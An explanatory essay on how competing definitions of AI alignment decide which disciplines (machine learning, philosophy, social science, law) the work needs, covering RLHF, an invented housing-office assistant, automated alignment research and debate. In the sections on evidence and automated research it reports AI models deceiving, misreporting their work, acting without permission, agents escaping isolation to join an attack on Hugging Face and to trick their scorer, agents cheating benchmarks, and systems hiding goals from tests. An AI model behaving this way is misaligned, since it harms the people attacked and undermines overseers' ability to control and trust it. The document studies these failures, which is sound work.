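# How the definition of AI alignment determines which disciplines it needs

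## What a definition of alignment decides

AI alignment is the effort to make artificial intelligence systems do what people intend, or what they ought to do. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, raised the concern before it had this name, warning in 1960 that people who give a machine a purpose had better be sure it is the purpose they really want. *Position* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) traces the phrase "AI alignment" to about 2016, when a few researchers used it in writing about future systems far more capable than any at the time. Engineers at AI companies began using the phrase for the products they were building, and critics of those products used it when discussing the harm they saw in them. It now also appears in philosophy journals and in papers by law professors.

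These groups disagree about who should do the work. One view is that alignment is mainly a job for experts in machine learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, writes by contrast of "limits to what can be done by technologists alone". LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, describes alignment as a problem of governance rather than of engineering alone. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, think it needs lawyers as well as computer scientists. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of earlier research, finds that authors often describe the problem as interdisciplinary, but that description does not specify which disciplines it needs or for what.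 These writers do not all mean the same thing by "alignment", and it is hard to say who is right without knowing what each would have the experts do.

### How developers train a language model

Much of the present argument is about language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. A language model estimates how a text continues, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. In pretraining, developers train it on an enormous body of text, mostly from the web, adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, so that its estimates get closer to the actual next token. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base, prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It names George W. Bush and then continues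 with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, which received further training, responds to the same prompt with two sentences on Bush's presidency and stops.

Developers call this further training post-training. The classic recipe, which OpenAI established in 2022 with a model called InstructGPT, has three steps. Developers first fine-tune the base model on a carefully chosen set of questions and answers, with the same next-token method, until it answers when someone asks. They then collect comparisons: a person reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. From a large number of such choices a second model, the reward model, learns to give any answer a score. In the usual version, which borrows the Bradley–Terry model from statistics, the scores r(A) and r(B) of two answers fix the probability that a human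 evaluator prefers A:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Evaluators are equally likely to choose either of two answers with equal scores, and have about an 88 per cent chance of choosing an answer that leads by two points. Training adjusts the reward model's scores until these probabilities fit the evaluators' actual choices. In the last step, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm (which learns by trial and reward) changes the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

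The score is only a prediction of which answer evaluators would pick. If they tend to pick confident answers over correct ones, confident answers score well and the language model learns to sound confident. Lambert describes the reward as, at best, a proxy that training can easily over-optimise. Developers therefore add terms that keep the model near its starting point.

RLHF is now one of several parts of post-training. For mathematics and code, developers also use rewards that a program can check, such as whether the final number is right. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, used about 147,000 hours of processor time on reinforcement learning for its R1 model, roughly 5 per cent of the 2.8 million hours that pretraining had taken, and Lambert expects such shares to grow. Other developers have a model grade answers against a written list of principles. Every method still depends on people, who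 choose the prompts, hire the evaluators and tell them what "better" means, write the principles, or decide that a correct final number is enough.

### What is aligned, and to what

Jha and colleagues call alignment a binary relation, meaning a relation between two things. They conclude that any definition has to say what one is aligning and what one is aligning it to.

Alignment may apply to a model's outputs on some test, the aim behind those outputs, or a whole arrangement of a system and the people around it. Jha and colleagues mention recommender systems that maximise clicks. Such a system matches its designers' wishes because it gets the clicks they asked for. But the same recommender may be badly misaligned when considered in use, with its audience, and judged by a standard such as truthfulness or social cohesion.

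The alignment target is what an AI system is supposed to be aligned with. Gabriel distinguishes a person's instructions, their intentions, the preferences their behaviour reveals, the preferences they would have if they were rational and well informed, their interests, and values. These can easily differ. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, designers trained an AI agent to maximise its score, and it went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. The agent followed its instructions, which took the form of a score, but did not do what its designers intended. Intentions can differ from interests just as easily, since people sometimes intend things that are bad for them.

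Following Gabriel, we can split alignment into a technical problem, how to make a system reliably follow a chosen target, and a normative problem, which target is right and who may choose it. A narrow definition of alignment covers only whether the system tries to do, or reliably does, what a given person or developer wants. A broad definition also covers whose wants or values count, or how the system affects society once people are using it. The same event can count as misalignment under one definition but not the other. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, points out that some writers call a system misaligned when it departs from a specified target, and others when it causes harm. A system can cause accidental harm while following its target, or depart from its target without causing harm. LaCroix would also treat alignment as a matter of degree, asking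 whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and with what trade-offs.

Five definitions matter most for the question of disciplines.

| Definition | What one is aligning | To what |
|---|---|---|
| Task reliability | A system's measurable behaviour on the tasks people give it | What its developers or users want done |
| Intent alignment | What the system is trying to do | What its operator wants it to do |
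| Value alignment | The conduct of a powerful AI system | Human values, or principles for people who disagree about values |
| Sociotechnical alignment | The system together with its users, institutions and setting | What is good for the society around it |
| Legal alignment | The design and operation of the system | Legal rules, principles and methods |

Jha and colleagues believe that three ideals of alignment compete. One is the everyday engineering sense, which they call task reliability. In this sense, any shortfall in competence counts as misalignment. OpenAI's researchers used "aligned" this way when they introduced InstructGPT, writing that language models could produce untruthful, toxic or unhelpful text and so were "not aligned with their users".

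Intent alignment comes from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who wrote in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018) that a system is aligned with its operator, H, if it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". He is referring to the system's motives, not its knowledge or ability, so a system that makes a mistake while trying to do what H wants is still aligned. He had previously used "the alignment problem" more broadly to mean the problem of building AI systems that share human values.

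Sociotechnical alignment is the least settled of the five. The table uses the sense from *Pluralism in AI Governance* (2026), which describes an AI system as a node in a network of institutions and takes collective welfare as the goal. Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, use the same term for the social desirability of the AI system's own behaviour, which is closer to value alignment. They also had annotators label 281 papers on language technology by the kind of behaviour each paper aimed for, and the most frequent label was "underspecified". The annotators worked from titles and abstracts, so some of those papers may well state their aim in the main text, though one would expect to find it in the abstract.

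Kolt and colleagues use "legal alignment" to mean building law and legal methods into the AI system itself. This differs from regulation, which uses law to govern the companies and people who build or deploy AI. They offer legal alignment as a lower bound that other kinds of alignment would add to.

### From a definition to a discipline

People who say that alignment needs philosophers, or that it doesn't, often rely on an unstated inference with four steps.

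1. A definition of alignment fixes which subproblems belong to alignment. If alignment means doing what the operator wants, then whether the operator ought to want it belongs to some other subject.
2. Each subproblem yields only to certain methods. Gabriel, for example, holds that data on what people choose cannot by themselves show what anyone ought to choose, because the people may be mistaken. Christiano expects the questions that his definition leaves out to need quite different techniques from the ones it keeps.
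3. Those methods are the competence of certain disciplines. Philosophers learn to test moral arguments, psychologists learn to run experiments on human judgement, and machine-learning researchers learn to train models and find out why they fail.
4. The definition therefore fixes which disciplines are central to alignment.

A discipline here means training in certain methods, which may not match a person's job title. For example, an engineer who has learnt to design surveys properly has some training in social science.

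"Central" also needs a definition, because people confuse it with "necessary" and "useful". A discipline is central to alignment, on a given definition of alignment, if its methods settle the questions that make up most of the work. It is necessary if at least one question, however small, cannot be answered without it, and merely useful if it makes the work quicker or better but others could manage without it. In a court case over a disputed will, for example, law is central because most of what the court has to settle is legal. If one of the heirs says the signature is forged, a handwriting examiner may be necessary too, because the court cannot rule without a finding on the signature, but that does not make handwriting analysis central to the case. A genealogist who saves the lawyers a week in the archives is useful, though they would have found the same records without her. A person can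 therefore accept that alignment needs a lawyer now and then and still deny that law is central to it.

### An invented case: the housing office

Suppose a city's housing office puts an assistant on its website to advise people on benefit claims. A company supplies the language model. The office gives the assistant the city's rules, and six caseworkers compare pairs of draft answers so that the company can tune the model with RLHF. A tenant writes that her adult son has moved back in and asks whether she will lose her rent support. The rules reduce the payment if a second adult in the home earns more than a set limit. The assistant replies, politely and with a link, that she will lose part of her support. But it used last year's limit, and she would lose nothing under this year's.

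Real assistants do similar work. In *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support*, Britain's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology announced GOV.UK Chat, which answers questions using tens of thousands of pages of official guidance. Benefits were among the most requested topics in its early trials.

If alignment means task reliability, the reply to the tenant is clearly a failure. Before calling the assistant aligned, the office has to know how often it correctly answers the questions claimants send in their own words, and whether it passes difficult cases to a person. The office also has to decide what counts as an error, which is harder than it looks. GOV.UK Chat reached 90 per cent accuracy in its final testing, according to Which?'s *Government launches AI chatbot*. Asked whether a person on £12,570 a year starts paying tax at that point, it says no. That is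 correct, because tax begins with the next penny, but it could mislead someone who wants to know when the deductions start. Machine learning is central because its engineers know how to test the assistant and fix the faults they find. The caseworkers' knowledge of benefits is necessary because an engineer cannot mark the answers without it. An editor who makes the answers easier to read is useful.

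On Christiano's definition the same reply may be no failure at all. He imagines an assistant that buys apples because it thinks the operator likes apples, when the operator prefers oranges. It was trying to do what the operator wanted and had a fact wrong, much like the housing assistant with its old table. The office would have to find out other things:

- whether the assistant is trying to inform tenants as the office wants, or is after something that looked the same during training, such as answers that caseworkers find reassuring;
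- whether it would go on trying in cases unlike the ones in its training;
- who the operator is (the office, the company or the tenant), and what the office wants, if its director would like fewer phone calls and its caseworkers would like complete claims;
- whether the six caseworkers marked as better the answers that the office would stand by, or the ones that read well at the end of a long day.

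The questions about what the assistant is trying to do fall to machine-learning researchers, who can examine the model's internals and test it under conditions that differ from its training. A psychologist or survey researcher is better trained to answer the question about the caseworkers' choices. Managers and lawyers can say who the operator is, and the office has to work out what it wants.

Suppose the company corrects the table and the assistant does exactly what the office wants. Under value alignment, someone must still decide whether the assistant should tell the tenant about a second benefit she did not ask about, which would help her and cost the city money. If she asks how to fill in the form so that her son does not appear on it, following her instructions would mean helping her deceive the office, which does some harm to everyone who claims honestly. And if the council wants spending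 down while tenants want their claims paid, somebody has to say whose wishes the assistant should serve and how to decide that fairly. Moral and political philosophers are trained to work through such questions, as are social choice theorists, who study how a group can combine conflicting preferences. Elected councillors have the authority to decide, which is different from having this training. Philosophy is central here, and machine learning is still necessary to get the chosen principles into the model.

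Under sociotechnical alignment, the office has to judge itself as well as the assistant. A tenant who reads that she will lose money may drop a claim she was entitled to make. If fewer people call, the office may close the phone line that people without internet access depend on. Caseworkers may come to trust the assistant over their own reading of the rules, and a tenant may be unable to learn the reasons for a decision and appeal. Someone has to investigate these effects. *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* (2025), on people applying for food assistance in the United States, reports that caseworkers interpreted the same policies inconsistently. Participants hoped that a language model would make the interpretations more uniform and explain why each item in a decision counted. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) mentions a randomised controlled trial in which chatbots helped caseworkers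 answer factual questions, provided that the chatbots were accurate. Sociologists, economists and scholars of public administration are trained to do this kind of research, so their disciplines would be central.

Legal alignment starts with deciding which law to follow. According to Kolt and colleagues, designers must choose the jurisdiction, the areas of law, the method of interpretation, the level of assurance, and the means of enforcement. For the housing office, benefit law and the city's own rules obviously apply, but so do discrimination law and perhaps data protection law, and the company's servers may be in another country. If the rule refers to an adult who "lives in the home" and the son sleeps there four nights a week, someone has to decide whether it covers him. The office must also choose between a high probability of lawful answers and a firmer guarantee, if one is available.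 New York's city chatbot shows the risk of unlawful answers. When The Markup and another news organisation, THE CITY, tested it in 2024, it suggested that landlords could discriminate against tenants with Section 8 vouchers, a federal rent subsidy. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that the city later planned to take the chatbot down.

Lawyers are central under this definition, but computer scientists are also needed to turn the rules into something a program can check. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) describes a system that checks food-assistance decisions in California against the state's written rules, using data from the state's record of contested cases. The agency's notice to a claimant is often the only public account of how it applied those rules. An assistant that only gives advice sends no such notice, so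 the housing office would have to record the rule behind each answer before a lawyer could check it.

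## Intent alignment and the case for machine-learning expertise

The case for treating alignment as mainly a machine-learning problem is easiest to make from Christiano's definition, under which an AI system is aligned if it is trying to do what its operator, H, wants. The alignment problem is then the problem of building powerful AI systems that meet this condition. *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* explains the idea with a human assistant who is trying as hard as possible to do what H wants. The assistant can still misunderstand an instruction, miss a bad side effect, or foresee it without realising that H would mind. They can even build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. Christiano still calls the assistant aligned because the motive is right. Teaching the assistant more about the world, or about H, would produce a better assistant but not a more aligned one.

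Philosophers distinguish de re and de dicto readings of "A is trying to do what H wants", and Christiano intends the de dicto one. On the de re reading, there is a particular thing that H wants, and A is trying to get that thing. On the de dicto reading, A is trying to do whatever fits the description "what H wants". An assistant who mistakenly buys apples for an H who prefers oranges fails on the de re reading but passes on the de dicto one. The de dicto reading also covers asking questions. An aligned assistant decides whether to check about the fruit by weighing how much H cares, how confident the assistant is, and how annoying the question would be. It can also misjudge whether to ask and still be aligned.

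Under Christiano's 2018 definition, neither moral nor factual errors count as misalignment, and working out which action is right is a separate problem. Christiano had first placed his problem within what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the control problem, which includes containment measures such as keeping an AI in a secure box so that it can do no harm whatever its motives are. The 2018 definition excludes those measures.

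Christiano accepts that a broader definition would be defensible, but he likes it less because it would bring in many subproblems that he thinks are much less urgent and likely to involve "totally different techniques". The argument about urgency is that a powerful system that sincerely tries to help will make mistakes but has every reason to accept correction, whereas a capable system with some other aim has a reason to resist it. Supporters of the definition add that many people already sincerely try to help someone else, while nobody knows how to write down the best possible behaviour for serving another person's goals. Building a sincere helper therefore looks more achievable than specifying ideal conduct in advance.

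The claim about techniques matters more for the choice of disciplines, and it depends on what the definition still counts as alignment.

### The problems that remain

One remaining problem is which goals training produces. Christiano thinks it is a mistake to assume that a system's goal will be whatever its developers trained it to maximise, and he compares training with evolution. Natural selection optimised humans for reproductive fitness, but people who use contraception plainly have other goals.

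Suppose the caseworkers in the housing office tend to rate reassuring answers higher, and most of those answers are also accurate. A model that aims to inform tenants and a model that aims to reassure caseworkers would then get nearly the same scores. The company's engineers would need to test their model on cases where the accurate answer is unwelcome to tell which kind they had. They could then train further copies with different data or a different reward to learn which part of the training made the difference. Developers of the largest models have the same problem. The Decoder reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, wants investigators of serious incidents to ask whether the misbehaviour goes back to particular reinforcement-learning runs. OpenAI says the alignment work on its GPT-6 Astra model extends from the mix of pre-training data to the grading of answers during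 reinforcement learning.

A goal that seems clear in training may not hold in a new setting. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents train unwanted behaviours out of small language models, and hid one test for each behaviour from the agents. The hidden tests changed the scenario, the subject matter or the format. For example, a model that had learnt to ignore instructions planted in a text then had to ignore them while using software tools. When the agents trained against a single benchmark (a standard test with a score), the improvement did not carry over to the hidden test. The number of agents can also matter. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, summarises a study in which teams of AI agents found more effective but less aligned solutions than agents working alone.

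Detecting a hidden goal is harder still, because a system with a goal its developers would object to has a reason to behave well whenever it detects signs of a test. Researchers can run audits with Petri, an open-source tool that Chen and colleagues used, in which one model invents scenarios and converses with the model under test, and a judge model scores the worst behaviour anywhere in the conversation. Researchers also read the reasoning that many models write out before they act. They can also record the numbers a model computes internally while it makes true and false statements, and check whether the two leave different patterns. To test whether a pattern causes the behaviour, they can strengthen or weaken it while the model is writing, a technique called activation steering.

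To find out which goal a training run has produced, researchers have to vary the training, test the result and examine the model, and people learn to do these things by studying machine learning. Moral argument and user surveys can't identify the goal. An experimental psychologist could help by designing tests that the subject can't see through, but would still need someone to retrain the model. So if alignment means intent alignment, and intent alignment consists mostly of this work, machine learning is central to it.

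### Task reliability

Task reliability, the sense of "aligned" in OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, looks narrower still. Christiano co-wrote the paper, so both senses were in use among the same people. Developers need no theory of motives to work on task reliability. They measure how often users get what they asked for and train the model to raise that rate.

But the two senses overlap only in part. The housing assistant's outdated income limit may have been a failure of task reliability alone. Conversely, an assistant that aims only to reassure caseworkers will look perfectly reliable until the accurate answer is one that would not reassure them.

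The ten failures Chen and colleagues chose to work on fall on both sides of this line. One is hallucination, where a model makes claims that a provided source does not support. Incompetence alone can cause this. Another is deception, which they define as stating something under pressure that the model knows to be false. When OpenAI announces that GPT-6 Astra is "better aligned" than its predecessor, a reader has to look at the tests to know which kind of improvement it means.

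### Evidence that the narrow problem is unsolved

Two events of 2026 suggest that developers cannot yet build systems that reliably try to do what their operators want, and that machine-learning researchers therefore still have substantial work to do under the narrow definition.

In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model fell short in alignment tests, which CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* says measure "whether a system follows human intent", a fair paraphrase of Christiano. It showed more deception than its predecessor and at times misreported what it had done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's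 head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* adds that the same model had become less prone to what OpenAI calls model laziness, which means stopping before a job is done. The two results may be connected. Developers who reward a model for getting past obstacles could easily teach it to treat a missing permission as another obstacle. OpenAI says it will investigate the cause. The company also says that GPT-6 Astra was better than its predecessor at staying within scope, so whatever produced that improvement did not reliably carry over to the next version.

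These are OpenAI's own tests, though, and part of the result could be a failure of judgement. Christiano allows that an aligned assistant may misjudge when to interrupt H. A model that goes ahead without asking might have been trying to respect the user's limits but misread them. The false reports of its own work are harder to explain as misjudgement.

The charitable reading is harder to apply to the Hugging Face incident. In July, during a security test, OpenAI agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined the agents' reasoning at OpenAI's offices. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*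 (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), says that the agents realised the activity was out of scope and unethical, and joined anyway. They thought joining would help a shared effort to trick the program that scored their test, and they were generally inclined to help one another. Many had tasks that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible.

Unlike the assistant who buys apples, who lacks a fact about H, these agents had the relevant fact and wrote it down. Their motives were at fault, so this counts as misalignment even on Christiano's forgiving definition. The investigators had only six days on the premises, and a model's written reasoning may not accurately reflect its motives. But if that reasoning is unreliable, researchers have lost one of their main ways of finding a hidden goal, and the narrow problem is further from a solution than the report suggests. A better sandbox, the sealed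 environment in which such agents run, might have prevented the attack, but it would not have made any of the agents more aligned.

### Whether AI agents can do the research

Machine-learning skill could be central to alignment and still become easy to obtain. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe human researchers as the bottleneck in alignment, because there are far more promising directions than people to pursue them. They built AI agents that outperformed human researchers on one open problem, how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) had already used an agent, with minimal human help, to reduce failures such as sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes.

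Chen and colleagues tried this on their ten failures, which also included power seeking, privacy violations and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read the research literature, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any result. A monitoring model checked the code. The agent then trained a small model for about half an hour on one processor, a separate program scored it, and the agent tried again. On each benchmark *b*, the score was the share of the distance to a perfect result that the method had covered:

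$$\text{closed}(b) = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}$$

A model that starts at 0.4 and reaches 0.7 has closed half the gap. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five benchmarks, so they could not succeed if they neglected one. A method that closed 90 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would have an ordinary average of 60 per cent but a geometric mean of zero.

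The agents improved all ten behaviours, and the top method for each also beat the untrained model on the hidden test. The methods kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger. The researchers rejected methods that damaged the model's general abilities, but their check could miss a drop of around 11 points. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases.

For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety had up to eight hours each to devise a method. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. However, the agents repeatedly revised their ideas after seeing results, which the people could not do. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, which biases it upwards. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat this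 as a direct comparison.

In Anthropic's shorter account of the study, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap on deception and the human researchers closed 20 per cent. This comparison needs care because the human figure averages the methods of six people, good and bad, while the agents' figure averages the final results of several runs. The agents' best method did 20 per cent better than the best human proposal.

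For work of this kind, machine-learning skill looks less scarce than it was. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers were paid $150 an hour. Giving agents a human idea to start from made no measurable difference to their results. In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours working on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model, and raised its score on an alignment audit to 65 per cent. The released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 per cent.

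However, people had to give the agents something to optimise. The researchers chose the failures, inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses by hand for each candidate benchmark, and decided which tests to hide. They also had to watch for cheating, which they confirmed in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of those cases, an agent had re-run the same model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. No benchmark exists for a failure that nobody has noticed, and a system that conceals a goal well will pass existing benchmarks. A company that hands alignment research to AI agents must also know whether those agents are trying to do what it wants, which is the original alignment problem.

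Automation therefore reduces the work of finding a fix once someone has defined the fault. This makes defining the fault well relatively more valuable, and an engineer is not always the best person to do it. One of the hidden tests for privacy, for example, came from the European Union's data protection law. If agents run most of the experiments, a laboratory's next hire might do more good by deciding what to measure, though researchers would still need machine-learning methods to determine whether a given fix works.

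### Difficulties with the definition

Some critics accept the distinction between motives and competence but doubt that all the urgent problems concern motives. An AI that sincerely wants to help could make an honest mistake and answer a moral question with an argument that is wrong but extremely persuasive. It might also change people's circumstances faster than their moral judgement can adapt. People whose values it had damaged in this way might well report that they were satisfied, and the system would still be aligned on Christiano's definition.

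Christiano agrees that the corruption of values is a real problem, but would have people study it separately under another name. He says his definition is meant to cover one urgent problem, not all of them. He prioritises AI motives because of a rough cost-benefit estimate, which he admits could change with the evidence, and has suggested that about ten people should work on motives for each person working on value corruption. Others on his side expect a well-motivated system to realise that people are unsure of their values, help them think those values through, and avoid irreversible steps in the meantime. Critics answer that wanting to help people understand their values is much easier than doing it, and that a system cannot tell which steps are irreversible, in the sense that matters, without some idea of what is valuable.

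This reply preserves the definition but somewhat weakens the argument from urgency. If the critics are right about the size of the danger, equally urgent work falls outside alignment as Christiano defines it, and that work probably does need other techniques, including those used by philosophers and by psychologists who study persuasion. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, Christiano said that his figure of 10 per cent for the risk from AI covered only cases where people try to build a system that does what they want and the system isn't even trying to do it. The figure left out most of the things people normally worry about.

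It is also hard to distinguish a mistaken helper from a system with the wrong goal. If the housing assistant has learnt to give answers that caseworkers find reassuring, it may be wrong about what the office wants, or it may not be aiming at what the office wants at all. One test would be to tell the assistant that the office prefers accuracy. A mistaken helper should then change its behaviour, as the apple-buyer would once H mentioned oranges. But a system that conceals its goal would do the same, at least while someone was checking. Christiano calls his definition "extremely imprecise" and hopes that a sharper concept lies behind it.

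He finds "what H wants" even more problematic than "trying", and says that clarifying the phrase is part of the alignment problem. This concession brings back some of what the definition seemed to exclude. His position is consistent if one separates two tasks. Finding out everything H wants can wait, and an aligned AI would help with it. Developers must first say what it would mean for a system to be guided by H's wants, including whether a passing impulse counts, or a wish that H would give up after an hour's thought. That question is partly philosophical, so even intent alignment may need philosophy, though it would be a small part of the work.

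The question gets harder when H is more than one person. The 2018 definition has a single operator. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano spoke of what "we" want an AI to do, and his stereotypical bad case was a system that wants paperclips while humanity wants to flourish. Everyone can agree that this case is bad, but the people in the housing office agree about much less, and a model cannot try to do what "the office" wants until someone has decided what that phrase means. In practice, developers who use RLHF leave that decision to their human evaluators, so in the housing office it depends on how well six caseworkers can judge the answers.

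## Human evaluators and the call for social scientists

How well human evaluators judge answers is a question about psychology. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, then at OpenAI, argued that most AI safety researchers lack the background to answer it.

They define alignment as making sure that AI systems reliably do what humans want. This is a narrow definition, but unlike Christiano's, it concerns what a system does rather than what it is trying to do. They use "what humans want" to mean roughly whatever leads people to choose one option over another, corrected by reflection. They add that differences between groups matter, but write almost entirely about a single person because the problem is already hard for one.

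Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. What a person wants is too complicated to write down as rules, so an AI system has to learn it from data.
2. The most important data are people's own answers to questions about what is better or worse.
3. People often answer such questions badly, and how badly depends on who answers and how one asks.
4. Researchers can find out how badly, and what would help, only by running experiments on people.
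5. Designing those experiments takes training that most machine-learning researchers lack and some social scientists have.

In a talk at the EA Global conference in London in 2018, Askell used the rule "do not harm someone needlessly" to show why rules fall short. Knocking someone over while shaking hands breaks this rule, but pushing someone out of the path of a car does not. People see the difference at once, but a computer would need a way to determine what counts as harm and when harm is justified. Applying a rule also requires factual information that a program may not have. Irving and Askell mention commercial programs for classifying faces by gender that misclassified about 1 per cent of white men and up to 34 per cent of black women. If a rule that referred to gender relied on such a program, it would work much worse for some people than for others.

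Several things lead people to give poor answers when asked what is better or worse. They have biases, such as favouring their own group. They may lack the necessary knowledge. Deciding whether an injury was malpractice, for example, can require knowing both medicine and law. Some questions, such as how to design the best transit system, need more thought than anyone can give them. Wording also affects answers. According to OpenAI's announcement of the paper, people's judgements of how wrong an action is can change when the question includes the word "morally".

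Irving and Askell would therefore like to aim for the answer a person would give with all the relevant knowledge, unlimited time, and help in noticing biases. Philosophers call this reflective equilibrium. It is unclear whether real people have such answers. Irving and Askell cite the economist Robert Sugden, who denies that each person has a perfectly rational agent inside them, hidden behind a faulty psychology.

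### The evaluator as part of the training method

Irving and Askell divide alignment into three tasks: defining human values, gathering data about them, and finding algorithms that learn from the data. They leave the algorithms to machine-learning papers. The first two tasks depend on how people reason, so social science matters even before anyone asks whose values should count or how AI affects society. The training method relies on human evaluators for measurements, so researchers need to find out how accurate those evaluators are.

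Better machine learning cannot make up for a biased evaluator. If the housing office's caseworkers make random mistakes, more comparisons will average them out. But suppose they all favour reassuring answers, so that reassurance adds two points on the reward model's scale while accuracy adds only one. A reassuring wrong answer then scores one point higher than a blunt accurate one, and by the Bradley–Terry formula the caseworkers will choose it about 73 per cent of the time. With ten times as many comparisons, the reward model would just predict this mistake more precisely. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), calls this systematic human error and lists limited attention, reasoning flaws and moral blind spots among its causes.

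Social science is therefore central to getting a good training signal, even on a narrow definition of alignment. That does not make it central to alignment as a whole, because machine-learning researchers would still have to look for hidden goals even if evaluators were perfect. Programs can also replace human evaluators for much of mathematics and code, but Irving and Askell were most worried about questions that programs cannot check.

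### How debate works

The hardest cases are answers that sound right but are wrong in ways the evaluator cannot see. Irving and Askell point out that an AI system trained on human ratings might have no notion of truth apart from what people rate highly, so it could mislead them without intending to. Scalable oversight refers to methods that let people supervise AI systems whose work they could not judge unaided. Irving and Askell focus on one of these methods, debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei had proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018).

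Two AI systems receive a question and each gives an answer. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors. The systems learn by playing this game many times. After training, a system can answer without a debate.

Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with the question of where to go on holiday. One AI system, Alice, suggests Alaska, and another, Bob, suggests Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer. Alice then points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. The judge had not thought of that and now leans towards Alaska. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer, she resigns and Bali wins. A judge who felt sure after hearing about the passport and stopped there would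 have chosen wrongly, so the debate continues until one side does not expect to change the judge's mind again. Alice cannot win by switching to Hawaii, because Bob only had to beat her first answer.

The judge in this debate hears nothing about beaches or jet lag. A complete case for Bali would have to cover every objection, every reply to each objection and so on, in a tree of arguments too large for anyone to read. But if Alice is good at debate, she raised the passport because it was her strongest objection, so when it fails, the judge has evidence that her others would have failed too. Similarly, a novice at the board game Go who can't evaluate strong players' moves can still see from the final score who won.

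For debate to work, lying has to be harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues call this their central claim. Irving and Askell hypothesize that the arguments that best convince a human judge will lead to true, useful answers.

The claim holds mathematically for an idealised judge. Let H be a fast computer program that reads a question q and some statements, and outputs 1 for yes or 0 for no. If Alice makes a statement x and Bob replies with y, perfect play lets the judge answer yes exactly when

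$$\exists x\, \forall y\;\; H(q, x, y) = 1$$

In words, Alice can make some statement that survives every possible reply. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every" and lets the same judge settle harder questions. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, given perfect play. A computer can solve these problems with a moderate amount of memory, though it may need an enormous amount of time. Without an opponent, the judge could settle only problems in NP, where a fast program can check a proposed solution. Most computer scientists believe that NP is much smaller than PSPACE.

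Counting prime numbers is one of Irving and colleagues' examples. Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,500 primes below a million, when there are 78,498. The judge cannot count them all. Alice also has to say how many lie in the lower half of the range, which fixes her figure for the upper half. Her total is wrong, so at least one of these figures must be wrong, and Bob identifies a wrong one. They split that half in the same way, and after about twenty rounds Alice is making a false claim about a single number. The judge only has to add, subtract and test whether that number is prime.

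Unlike H, a human judge can be flattered and does not always apply the same test. Irving and colleagues call the results from complexity theory "analogies only". Their first experiment used a program as the judge instead of a human. Two AI agents competed to convince the program, which tried to recognise handwritten digits from a few pixels. With six pixels, debate raised the program's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent.

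### How good a judge has to be

Irving and Askell suspect that debate amplifies the judge's existing tendencies. A biased judge who is willing to drop a bias when someone points it out will judge better with debaters than alone. A judge who likes to hear the bias confirmed will reward the debater who confirms it, so training will produce systems that are very good at confirming it. In a talk, Askell described a threshold of "rationality and goodness" above which debate strengthens people's good qualities and below which it strengthens their bad ones.

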